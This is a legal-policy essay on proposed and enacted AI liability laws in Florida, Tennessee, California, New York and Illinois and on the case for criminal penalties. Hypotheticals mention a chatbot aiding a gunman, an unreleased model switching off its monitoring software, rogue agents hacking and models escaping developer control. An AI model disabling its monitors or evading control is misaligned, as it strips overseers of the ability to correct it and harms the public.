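Under Florida's existing law, an accomplice must intend the crime, and a manslaughter charge requires proof that the developer caused the death. A legislature can remove either obstacle by creating a new crime, but it must decide what conduct to forbid, what mental state to require, who can be guilty and what the punishment should be. Uthmeier proposed such a crime for Florida in September 2026 but did not specify the conduct or the mental state. A Tennessee bill specified all four and would have made it a serious felony to train a chatbot to comfort people. Tennessee's legislators dropped the crime before they passed the bill.

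### Florida's proposal

Uthmeier announced the plan in Tampa on September 8 and was most specific about who would be liable. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, a company would be liable if it owned, controlled or distributed an AI product that took part in a crime. The law would also cover companies with "practical control" over how the product is designed, trained and deployed, or over its safety settings. In the bus-station case, that describes both the developer and the deployer, and it might also describe a cloud company that hosts the model. Uthmeier said the law could extend to social media companies too, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026).

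The forbidden conduct is much less clear. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* pointed out that nobody has explained when an AI system has "participated" in a crime. The word could cover planning a robbery or correcting the spelling in a ransom note. Uthmeier has expanded his investigation of OpenAI to the killing of two University of South Florida students, in which the suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body. It is debatable whether answering that question would count as participating in the murders.

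Uthmeier also spoke of products that "aid or abet" crimes. If the bill used those words in their ordinary legal sense, prosecutors would again have to prove intent, and the new crime would add little to existing law. The word "participates" would help prosecutors more, because they could show that the chatbot took part in the attack without proving that the victims would have lived if it had refused to answer.

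The bill may not require a human to have committed a crime. Uthmeier described his target as chatbots that "break the law", which could include an AI agent that breaks into a computer system on its own. But a chatbot has no guilty mind in law, so the statute would have to specify which crimes it can commit and how a prosecutor proves them.

Uthmeier's office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Strict liability would make almost every large developer guilty, while a recklessness requirement would make the testers' memo the central evidence in the bus-station case. If the statute did not specify a mental state, Florida's courts might supply one, as the Florida Supreme Court did in *State v. Giorgetti* (2004) when it read a knowledge requirement into a sex-offender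 registration law. A court that did the same here would have to decide whether the developer must have known about the particular criminal or only that its chatbot sometimes helps criminals.

The proposed penalties are fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and, in some cases, suspension of the company's business in Florida after a conviction. Monitoring may be the most useful, as long as a company could not refuse it the way PG&E could refuse probation. Suspension would hurt a developer more than most fines, but it would also take the product away from law-abiding users in the state.

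The announced penalties do not include prison. Uthmeier acknowledged that "you can't lock up a company" and said his investigators were looking at how much executives knew (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). He was describing the existing investigation and has not said whether the new crime would apply to executives.

### The Florida Legislature

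The proposal had not become a published bill by early December 2026. Uthmeier said several lawmakers were interested, but the next regular session does not begin until March 2027, according to *Florida Government Weekly Roundup* (2026).

Governor Ron DeSantis wanted stricter AI rules but had chosen civil penalties. His "AI Bill of Rights" would have required companion chatbot companies to give parents certain controls and keep harmful material from minors. The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026) treated "knowing or reckless" violations as unfair trade practices. The Miami Herald reported that the version for a special session in April gave companies 45 days to correct a problem before they could face penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. The Senate passed that version 37 to 1 (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*).

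The House would not take it up. Its speaker, Daniel Perez, wanted Congress to act first and said the state would have to step in only if Congress failed, the Miami Herald reported. On November 17, his successor, Sam Garrison, urged the House to treat the dangers of AI as urgent (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*, 2026). Garrison also announced a new committee on advanced technology (The Miami Focal, *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings*, 2026).

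This makes some kind of AI law more likely in 2027, but not necessarily Uthmeier's. Garrison warned of AI that improves itself until humans lose control of it, and a crime based on chatbots that help gunmen would do little to prevent that. DeSantis's final term ends in January, so he will not be able to sign or veto the bill.

### Tennessee's training felony

Tennessee's bill was far more precise. Senator Becky Massey and Representative Mary Littleton sponsored it, and Massey filed the Senate version in December 2025. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493*, identical to House Bill 1455, made it an offense "to knowingly train artificial intelligence to" do any of eight things. Two concerned violence:

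- "Encourage or otherwise support the act of suicide"
- "Encourage or otherwise support the act of criminal homicide"

Another prohibition covered AI that urges people to cut themselves off from family and friends or to hand over financial information, and another covered AI that poses as a licensed health professional. The other four concerned AI that behaves like a person, and prohibited training it to "provide emotional support", to act as a companion, to interact in a way that makes someone feel a friendship could develop, or to "simulate a human being, including in appearance, voice, or other mannerisms".

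Every violation was a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder. The bill did not state the sentence, but Tennessee's sentencing code sets 15 to 60 years for that class, and a first offender would normally face 15 to 25. Training a chatbot to be a good listener could therefore have brought a longer sentence than deliberately assisting a suicide, which is a Class D felony with a range of 2 to 12 years.

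The bill defined "person" to include companies. Under Tennessee's attribution rule, any employee's guilt would probably have been enough to convict the developer, without proof that a senior manager knew. But the maximum fine for a company convicted of a Class A felony is $350,000. The bill also let injured people sue for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, so three successful plaintiffs could have cost the developer more than the fine. A judge in such a suit could have ordered the company to shut the system down until it was retrained.

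The crime would have been complete once the training happened, so prosecutors would have had to prove the purpose of the training but not that anyone was hurt. Chatbots that have encouraged suicide appear to have done so as a side effect of training for other purposes, such as agreeing with users and keeping conversations going. A developer that knew about this side effect would not clearly have trained its model "to" encourage suicide. Developers do, however, deliberately train for warmth and describe it in public documents. The felony would therefore have been easier to prove for warmth than for encouraging suicide.

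The bill also would not have covered the managers' fault in the bus-station case, which was releasing the model despite the testers' memo. The testers wrote that memo after the model had been trained, and the bill did not mention releasing a model.

Because of another drafting error, the bill's exemptions had no effect if read literally. Its definition of "artificial intelligence chatbot" left out customer service bots, characters in video games and simple voice assistants. But the crime applied to training "artificial intelligence", which the bill defined much more broadly, with chatbots as only one example. A judge might have honored the exemptions anyway, because the sponsors plainly meant them to have some effect.

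### How the felony became a study

Tennessee did not make it a felony to train companion chatbots, although several websites report that it did. Legislators amended the bill before passing it, according to the record of votes and amendments on FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. The Senate Judiciary Committee recommended the bill with an amendment on March 24, 2026, by seven votes to none, with two members present but not voting. On April 23, the Senate withdrew two amendments, adopted a third and passed the bill 27 to 0. The House withdrew three amendments the same day, adopted a fourth and passed the bill 88 to 0. The Senate then accepted the House version by 26 votes to 4.

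The governor signed the bill on May 22, and it became Public Chapter 1066. It requires the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, a state research body, to study AI and report to the governor and the two speakers by January 31, 2027. The law creates no crime, but it is easy to confuse with the original proposal because it kept the bill number and its official description still lists the criminal code among the titles it amends.

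The unanimous votes don't show how much support the felony had, because neither chamber passed it. The commission could still recommend a narrower crime.

### A grieving user

The two drafts would work differently for a general-purpose chatbot. Suppose a woman in Nashville tells one that her husband has died. It says it is sorry, asks what he was like and suggests that she call her sister. The developer trained it to answer people in distress this way.

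Under the Tennessee bill, that training would be a felony even though the conversation helped her, because the developer knowingly taught the assistant to provide emotional support. If she then said she wanted to die, the same problem would arise. A careful developer trains its model to respond kindly and direct her to a crisis line, but a kind response is also emotional support. The developer could avoid the risk of prosecution only by training the assistant to be cold to a suicidal person.

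Florida's proposal would not apply to the first conversation, because nobody committed a crime. It might apply if the chatbot helped her kill herself, since Florida treats deliberately assisting a suicide as manslaughter. But the chatbot would not have helped a human offender, so the result would depend on whether a chatbot can commit the crime by itself. Because liability depends on another crime, Florida's proposal would not cover ordinary comforting conversations. The new offense would, however, extend to every crime in the criminal code unless the legislature lists specific ones.

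### An open-weight model altered by others

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, change and run it. Suppose hobbyists download such a model, remove its safeguards and retrain it to praise violence, and a man then uses the altered version to plan a shooting.

The hobbyists would have been guilty under the Tennessee bill. The original developer's liability was less certain, because the bill's definition of training included developing a large language model while knowing that it "will be used to teach the A.I." Any developer that publishes its weights knows that people will build on them. The better reading is that the developer must also know of a forbidden aim, but companion apps are a popular use of open-weight models, so a prosecutor could argue that the developer knew some users would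 build them. That argument would be harder to make about the hobbyists' violent version.

In Florida, the result depends on the meaning of "practical control". The developer distributed the model and controlled its design and original training, but had no control over the safety settings by the time of the shooting. State AG Report's *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable* describes the proposal as covering companies that own, control, distribute *and* profit from a system, but also says that owning, controlling *or* distributing is enough. A developer that gives its weights away might escape liability if all four are required, but not if distributing is enough.

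Under a clearer draft, the hobbyists' changes would not excuse the developer if the unaltered model would have given the gunman the same help. If it would not have, the developer should be guilty only if it was at fault in releasing a model whose safeguards were so easy to remove. Legislators may disagree about where to set that limit, but they need to set one, because suspension and monitoring would not affect copies already on people's computers.

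### Vagueness and overbreadth

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives police and prosecutors too much freedom to decide what it forbids. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people whom the police stopped to show "credible and reliable" identification. The law did not define that phrase, so each officer could decide what identification was enough.

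Florida's "participates" would have the same vagueness problem if the bill did not define it. Tennessee's ban on AI that makes someone feel a friendship could develop would have it too, because some people feel that way about a very simple program and others never would. Requiring knowledge can reduce vagueness, since it protects people who break a law by accident, but it helps less when what they must know is itself unclear.

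A law can regulate products by their purpose without being unconstitutionally vague. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's licensing rules for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. Those rules carried civil penalties, and the Court said it tolerates more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, so a felony for AI developers would need tighter wording.

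Overbreadth is a separate objection, based on the First Amendment. Even a clear law is overbroad if it punishes a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate uses. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty because it could also cover hunting videos. Tennessee's ban on simulating a human voice could have covered audiobook narration, language lessons and practice patients for nursing students. The bill defined the crime by what the model would say and how it would sound, so the state would have a weak argument that training software is conduct rather than speech.

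Even the ban on encouraging suicide might have been struck down. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse in Minnesota, posed online as a suicidal woman and urged people to kill themselves. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide, but not merely for advising or encouraging one. That decision does not bind Tennessee's courts. They might also have saved the homicide clause by reading "encourage" narrowly, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Hansen*, where it took the word in a federal immigration law to mean soliciting or helping with unlawful acts. That reading fits suicide less well, because suicide is not a crime.

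### The federal GUARD Act and other drafts

The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, avoids several of these mistakes. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to check users' ages. It would also make it a federal crime to design, develop or offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. A second crime, with the same mental states, would cover chatbots that encourage suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. The maximum punishment for each offense is a $100,000 fine.

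| | Florida proposal (September 2026) | Tennessee bill as introduced | GUARD Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | Having an AI product that "participates" in a crime, not defined | Training AI for any of eight aims | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that poses certain dangers |
| Mental state | Not stated | Knowledge | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Who is liable | Companies that own, control or distribute the product | Individuals and companies | Individuals and companies |
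| Penalty | Fines, payments to victims, monitoring, suspension in the state | 15 to 60 years in prison, or a company fine of up to $350,000 | Fine of up to $100,000 per offense |

The GUARD Act covers offering a chatbot as well as building it, so a prosecutor could rely on a warning the developer received after training. The act's criminal provisions do not cover ordinary emotional support for adults. In the bus-station case, the developer could argue that telling a gunman when a hall is crowded is not the same as encouraging him. Even if the prosecutor won, the fine would be trivial for a large developer unless "per offense" meant each conversation rather than each chatbot.

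Most state bills on chatbots have relied on civil penalties, even for conduct close to what Tennessee wanted to punish as a felony. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to incite suicide, violence or other crimes. The state's attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. The Texas law requires a more culpable state of mind than the GUARD Act does, but its penalties do not include prison.

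### Crimes for users and crimes for developers

Florida's existing AI crimes mostly target people who make or spread illegal content. In March 2026 DeSantis signed House Bill 1159, which made creating AI-generated child sexual abuse material a second-degree felony, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The Florida Attorney General's Office cites a 135-year sentence for a man who possessed abuse material, some of it AI-generated. A person or group that leaves a required AI disclosure off a political ad can also be guilty of a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

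These crimes are easier to write than a crime for developers because the defendant chose the illegal image or paid for the ad. Under House Bill 1159, a company that built an image generator would not be guilty merely because someone misused the generator. Counting such laws as developer liability greatly overstates how common that liability is.

One Tennessee law does apply to developers. Since July 2025, it has been a felony there to knowingly produce, distribute or possess software specifically designed to create AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The words "specifically designed" give toolmakers clear warning and protect a company if someone else misuses its general-purpose image model. A Florida law on violence with the same wording would not cover OpenAI, because ChatGPT was not specifically designed to help gunmen. To prosecute the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, Florida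 would have to base the crime on how the company handled a known danger, and define both the danger and what the company had to do about it.

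## Why the enacted frontier safety laws use civil penalties

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on how the largest developers must handle dangers in their models, and all three laws rely on civil penalties. California came closest to using criminal law in 2024, with a bill, SB 1047, that would have required executives to certify their company's compliance under penalty of perjury. The bill's author dropped that requirement before the final vote, and none of the three enacted laws includes it.

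### Perjury in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to make developers of the most expensive models take precautions against disasters such as mass-casualty attacks. The bill required them, among other things, to be able to shut a model down promptly. An early version also required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a certificate of compliance each year under penalty of perjury. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review the certificates, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*.

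Perjury is a felony in California, with a maximum sentence of four years. If a chief technology officer had certified compliance knowing that the company's shutdown system had failed its last test, a prosecutor could have charged her with perjury without proving that the failure hurt anyone.

Critics of the bill, including the startup investor Y Combinator, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse their models. Supporters answered that perjury requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake would not be a crime. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the meaning of perjury among the four most significant points that opponents misrepresented.

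The supporters were right about honest mistakes, but the critics had a stronger case than the supporters acknowledged. California law treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a lie. An executive who signed the certificate without checking anything might therefore have been at risk of criminal liability, although a sincere belief that the certificate was true would still have been a defense.

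Early versions of the bill also required a prediction from developers seeking an exemption from most of its duties. They had to reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in their models, including ones that might appear after further training. The bill excused good-faith errors about this exemption if the developer reported them promptly. Even so, an executive whose engineers had emailed her their doubts would have been reluctant to defend her good faith before a jury.

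Wiener removed the perjury clause in August 2024. According to the supporters' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the amended bill created no new criminal liability. The certificates became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the state attorney general. Wiener said a civil penalty was enough to deter people from lying to the government. The amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

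Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September anyway. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by the technology industry association CCIA, attributes the veto to his concern that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. By then the bill had no criminal penalties, so the veto was not a judgment on them.

### The move to transparency

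After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended what it called a "trust but verify" approach and took no position on any particular bill. Wiener then turned SB 53, which he had already introduced, into a law mainly about disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Michigan had left out some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers.

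According to a September 2025 California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

New York followed a similar path. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation, according to Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators amend it, complaining that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement she signed in March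 2026 does not ban releases and has a much lower maximum penalty. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes it as bringing New York neatly into line with California.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, added an annual independent audit to the same basic design. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three laws look like an intentionally coordinated set. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill and that only five senators and no House members voted against it. A bill threatening those companies' executives with prison probably would not have had the same support.

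### What the three laws punish

The penalty clauses are nearly identical in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A large frontier developer owes a civil penalty if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance
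- fails to report a serious incident
- breaks its own safety framework, the published plan that describes how it manages catastrophic risk

Illinois also penalizes a developer that skips its audit. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to these limits:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (frameworks and audits from 2028) |
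| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Who can sue for the penalty | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |

In New York and Illinois, a large developer must also file a statement identifying itself and its main owners. The state agency that receives these statements can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day one is missing or contains uncorrected false information.

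A "large" developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue. All three laws also forbid smaller frontier developers from lying about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clauses do not apply to them.

Civil penalties suit most of these duties. A late report or an incomplete document is rarely blameworthy enough for a criminal conviction, and an attorney general can seek a civil penalty without proving a guilty mind. For example, a perjury prosecutor would have to prove that an executive did not believe what she signed. Under the three laws' rules on false statements, a company can face a penalty even for a sincere but careless statement, because the exemption covers only statements that are both honest and reasonable.

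The laws do not list causing harm as a violation. They define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve specific conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If such an incident killed 60 people, a developer that had followed its framework, told the truth and reported on time would owe no penalty under these laws. If it had reported late, it would owe a penalty only for the late report.

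The bus-station attack involved three victims and a gun, which falls well short of the definition. The developer probably wouldn't have to report it either, because the chatbot was answering a user rather than escaping anyone's control.

The clause on safety frameworks comes closest to punishing unsafe conduct. If a developer promised in its framework to delay the release of any model that failed a biological weapons safety test, releasing such a model on schedule would be a violation. But the developer writes the framework, so it can reduce its exposure by promising less or by using vague language. The laws limit this only partly, by listing the topics a framework must cover. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing such frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

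### A lie to a state agency

All three laws leave a developer's duties under other laws in place, so general criminal statutes still apply. False-statement statutes are the most relevant because the new laws require developers to tell the state so much.

Suppose a large developer tests an unreleased model that its own staff use, and the model switches off the software that monitors it. The head of safety tells a vice president. In early 2027 she sends New York's AI office the summary of internal risks that the RAISE Act requires every three months, and writes that no test found a way around the company's controls. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Depending on what else happened, prosecutors could also consider these charges:

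- **Offering a false instrument for filing.** This is a misdemeanor if she knew the summary was false when she sent it to the office for filing. It is a felony, with up to four years in prison, if she also intended to defraud the state.
- **Falsifying business records.** This would apply if someone altered or deleted the test log with intent to defraud. It becomes a felony if the intent included concealing another crime.
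- **Tampering with physical evidence.** This felony would apply if someone hid or destroyed the results to keep them out of an expected official proceeding.
- **Fraud.** State or federal fraud charges would be possible if the company used the same lie to get money from customers or investors.
- **A federal false statement.** This carries up to five years in prison, but the lie must concern a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. It might apply if she sent the same summary to a federal agency that was evaluating the model.

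The false-filing charge fits best. The felony version does not require the state to lose money. In *People v. Kase* (1981), New York's highest court upheld a conviction for filing false papers with the state's liquor regulator, reasoning that misleading an agency so that it can't carry out the law defrauds the state. The vice president's summary could likewise keep the AI office from carrying out the law.

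Her company could also be guilty, but it would be guilty of the felony only if she was senior enough to count as a high managerial agent. Convicting the company might achieve little, because New York's usual maximum fine for a corporate felony is $10,000, or double the company's gain from the crime if that is higher. The civil penalty could be 100 times the $10,000 fine.

Perjury is not on the list because the RAISE Act does not require anyone to swear to the summary. The AI office can make rules to implement the Act and might try to require a sworn statement, which would restore much of what Wiener removed from SB 1047.

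If the vice president had sent no summary, she would have made no false statement, and the missing summary would lead only to a civil penalty. The case would be harder if she had sent a summary that described the successful tests but left out the failed one, because prosecutors would have to show that the omission made what she wrote false.

Retaliating against an employee for reporting a developer's lie could be a separate crime in some states. SB 315 amends Illinois's Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against employees who disclose violations of the AI law in good faith. Violating the Whistleblower Act is a Class A misdemeanor under *740 ILCS 174/25*. An Illinois employer could therefore commit a crime by firing someone who reported a missed audit, though missing the audit is only a civil violation. California's older whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves in force, also makes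 retaliation a misdemeanor.

### The Illinois bill to shield developers

While Illinois legislators were considering SB 315, they also had before them SB 3444, a bill that would have reduced developers' liability. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026. OpenAI supported the bill, according to a Wired report cited by Tolomia (2026) in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*.

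The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defined "critical harms" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from certain weapons or from AI acting without meaningful human intervention. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable" for such harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. A developer with its own protocol could instead qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models.

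The bill did not specify whether "liable" meant civil liability, criminal liability or both. News reports treated the bill as a shield against lawsuits, which is the more natural reading, but a defense lawyer could have argued that it also covered prosecutions.

Whether the shield covered criminal liability would have made almost no difference for homicide, because even involuntary manslaughter requires recklessness in Illinois and the shield did not protect reckless developers. It would have mattered more for crimes of negligence or strict liability. If Illinois had later made it a crime for executives to fail to prevent a dangerous release, a developer prosecuted after a catastrophe might have claimed that the shield barred the charges. That argument would not have worked against charges of lying to the state, because the shield covered only liability for critical harms.

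The bill would have affected civil suits much more. Victims of a catastrophe normally need to prove only negligence, but the bill would have made them prove at least recklessness to win against a qualifying developer. The bus-station victims would have kept their ordinary claims because the attack was too small to count as a critical harm.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Wired that SB 3444 had a slim chance of passing. He said 90 percent of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The poll is weak evidence of opposition to the bill, because an opponent commissioned it and the question he described did not include the bill's conditions.

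Wisor was right about the bill's chances in the spring session. According to the bill history in Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline from March 27 to April 24, then to May 15 and May 22. On May 22 it sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee without a recorded vote on it. About six weeks later, Pritzker signed SB 315, which contains no such shield.

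## The arguments for and against criminal penalties

A developer can owe at most $1 million for a first violation of the new frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Supporters of criminal penalties argue that a sum like this will not change how a large company behaves, and that some conduct deserves a conviction even if it deters no one. Opponents expect prosecutions to make developers too cautious and too secretive. Research on other kinds of corporate crime offers some evidence about deterrence, but it does not strongly support either side.

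### What a penalty has to cost

A company that cares only about money will break a safety rule if it gains more than the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty times the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a developer saves $40 million by skipping a safety fix, and the state punishes half of such violations. The penalty then has to exceed $80 million to deter the developer. At the same rate of punishment, a $1 million penalty would deter only shortcuts that saved less than $500,000.

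Courts often cannot tell what a company gained, so another approach is to base the fine on the harm. If a release does $1 billion of harm and the state punishes half of such releases, a $2 billion fine makes the developer's expected penalty equal to the harm. The developer then has reason to pay for any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The $1 million maximum is one two-thousandth of that fine, and 0.002 percent of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion annually.

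That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the three laws punish violations such as late reports and broken promises, and victims can still sue over the harm itself. The table adds private damages. Its figures are invented, and it assumes that victims who win recover all their losses, up to the value of the company's assets.

| Harm | What the developer faces | Expected payment | Share of the harm |
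|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | A $1 million penalty, half the time | $500,000 | 0.05% |
| $1 billion | The same penalty and full damages, each half the time | $500.5 million | About 50% |
| $1 billion | A $1 billion fine and full damages, each half the time | $1 billion | 100% |
| $100 billion | Full damages, half the time, from a company with $20 billion in assets | $10 billion | 10% |

Damages therefore halve the fine the state needs to impose for a $1 billion harm. They help much less when the harm exceeds the company's assets, and a larger fine doesn't help either, because the company has nothing left to pay it with.

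Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, a figure chosen because it is roughly the most that a company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could clearly pay. It was less clear that startups could, since most of their value lay in their staff and ideas, though the leading ones have grown enormously since then. But a catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion.

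None of this by itself requires criminal law. A legislature could create a civil penalty of $2 billion, while state criminal fines on companies can be tiny, such as the $10,000 per death that PG&E was fined. The deterrence argument for criminal law is therefore mainly an argument for punishing executives.

### Penalties for executives

Anthony Aguirre, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, expects lawsuits against developers to take years and end in fines that are "inconsequential to these companies". In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he therefore proposes personal liability for executives, in some cases criminal. It would apply to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Developers of systems that lack one of these, or that have strong enough safety guarantees, could qualify for ordinary fault-based liability.

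The investor Giorgos Tsetis (2026) writes in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that executives can make billions from decisions that endanger the public while risking nothing personally. He wants individuals to face consequences but leaves open whether these should be civil or criminal. His investments include Anthropic and xAI, so such rules would also burden companies he has a stake in.

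One argument for criminal penalties is that prison, unlike a fine, can still punish an executive whose company is bankrupt, and that no employer or insurer can serve the sentence for her.

However, the deterrent effect of prison also depends on the chance of punishment. If a chief executive has a 1 percent chance of a one-year sentence, her expected punishment is less than four days. She may dread it much more than that suggests, and an indictment alone can end a career. But Trout also expects the founders of AI companies to be overconfident and to race for market share. An executive who is certain her model will never cause a catastrophe won't worry much about the punishment for causing one.

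A developer might worry about the punishment for skipping a required test, because she would know she was skipping it. This is a reason to punish dangerous conduct without waiting for a disaster.

A bipartisan group of senators has adopted the deterrence argument, saying that civil and criminal liability would give companies more incentive to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

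### Deserved punishment

The argument from desert is that concealing a known lethal defect is a serious wrong, and that a conviction condemns it in a way that a payment cannot. Suppose the developer's managers in the bus-station case had also deleted the testers' memo and told customers that the model had passed every test. Many people would think a fine inadequate, even if no punishment would deter other companies.

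*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) argues against relying on civil suits alone because damages move money from one party to another and "say nothing about the wrongfulness of the conduct." That is too strong, since juries award punitive damages because they think a defendant behaved outrageously. But a company can usually settle a civil suit without admitting anything, and it is much harder to plead guilty without admitting guilt.

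It is less clear that a company can deserve condemnation. Slabe answers that a conviction affects the people behind the company, including shareholders, who could lose money, and officers, whose reputations could suffer. But most shareholders knew nothing about the memo, and pension savers with a small stake in the developer have done nothing to deserve punishment. The argument from desert supports convicting the managers who deleted the memo much more clearly than it supports fining the company.

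In *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argues that AI companies are failing to control a product they know to be dangerous. The comparison to drunk driving helps explain why someone could deserve punishment for creating a risk, even if by luck nobody was hurt. But AI developers have no equivalent of the blood alcohol limit, which a breath test can measure, and their models may do a great deal of good, while drunk driving does not benefit the public.

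Tsetis also argues that the law is inconsistent. An executive who misstates revenue to investors can be personally liable, but he thinks one whose decisions contribute to a suicide or a cyberattack faces no personal legal jeopardy. Existing law is not quite that lenient, because manslaughter and fraud statutes apply to executives too. He is right that investors are better protected in practice, since securities law specifies what executives must report and no comparable law specifies when a model is too dangerous to release.

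Desert also limits what the state may punish. If a developer tested its model carefully and fixed the problems it found but still missed one, its executives do not deserve to be convicted. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026), raises the idea of prosecuting executives whenever an autonomous system they created breaks the law. Such a rule might deter, but desert could not justify it, because it would also punish executives whose companies had taken care.

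### Too much caution

Making a developer pay for all the harm its model does can keep a useful model off the market. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion, give users another $5 billion in benefits that they don't pay for, and do $2 billion of harm. Releasing it would leave society, including the developer, $4 billion better off. But a developer that had to pay for the harm would expect to lose $1 billion and so would not release it.

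This objection also applies to civil damages, and opponents of AI liability have used it against both civil and criminal laws. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that two Hawley bills, one of which would let people sue when AI products harm them, would set back American AI and the economy. Prison makes the problem worse because the executive who approves a release bears the whole risk of a sentence but receives only part of the company's profit and none of the users' $5 billion. She could reasonably delay a medical model for a year to reduce a small chance of prosecution, since she would not be prosecuted for leaving patients without it.

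The strength of this objection depends on the mental state the crime requires. Under strict liability, even a careful executive takes a personal risk with every release. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability partly for this reason, noting that transporting nuclear waste serves one purpose, while AI has unbounded uses. Under a recklessness rule, the jury must decide whether the risk was justified, so the $5 billion in benefits counts in the executive's favor.

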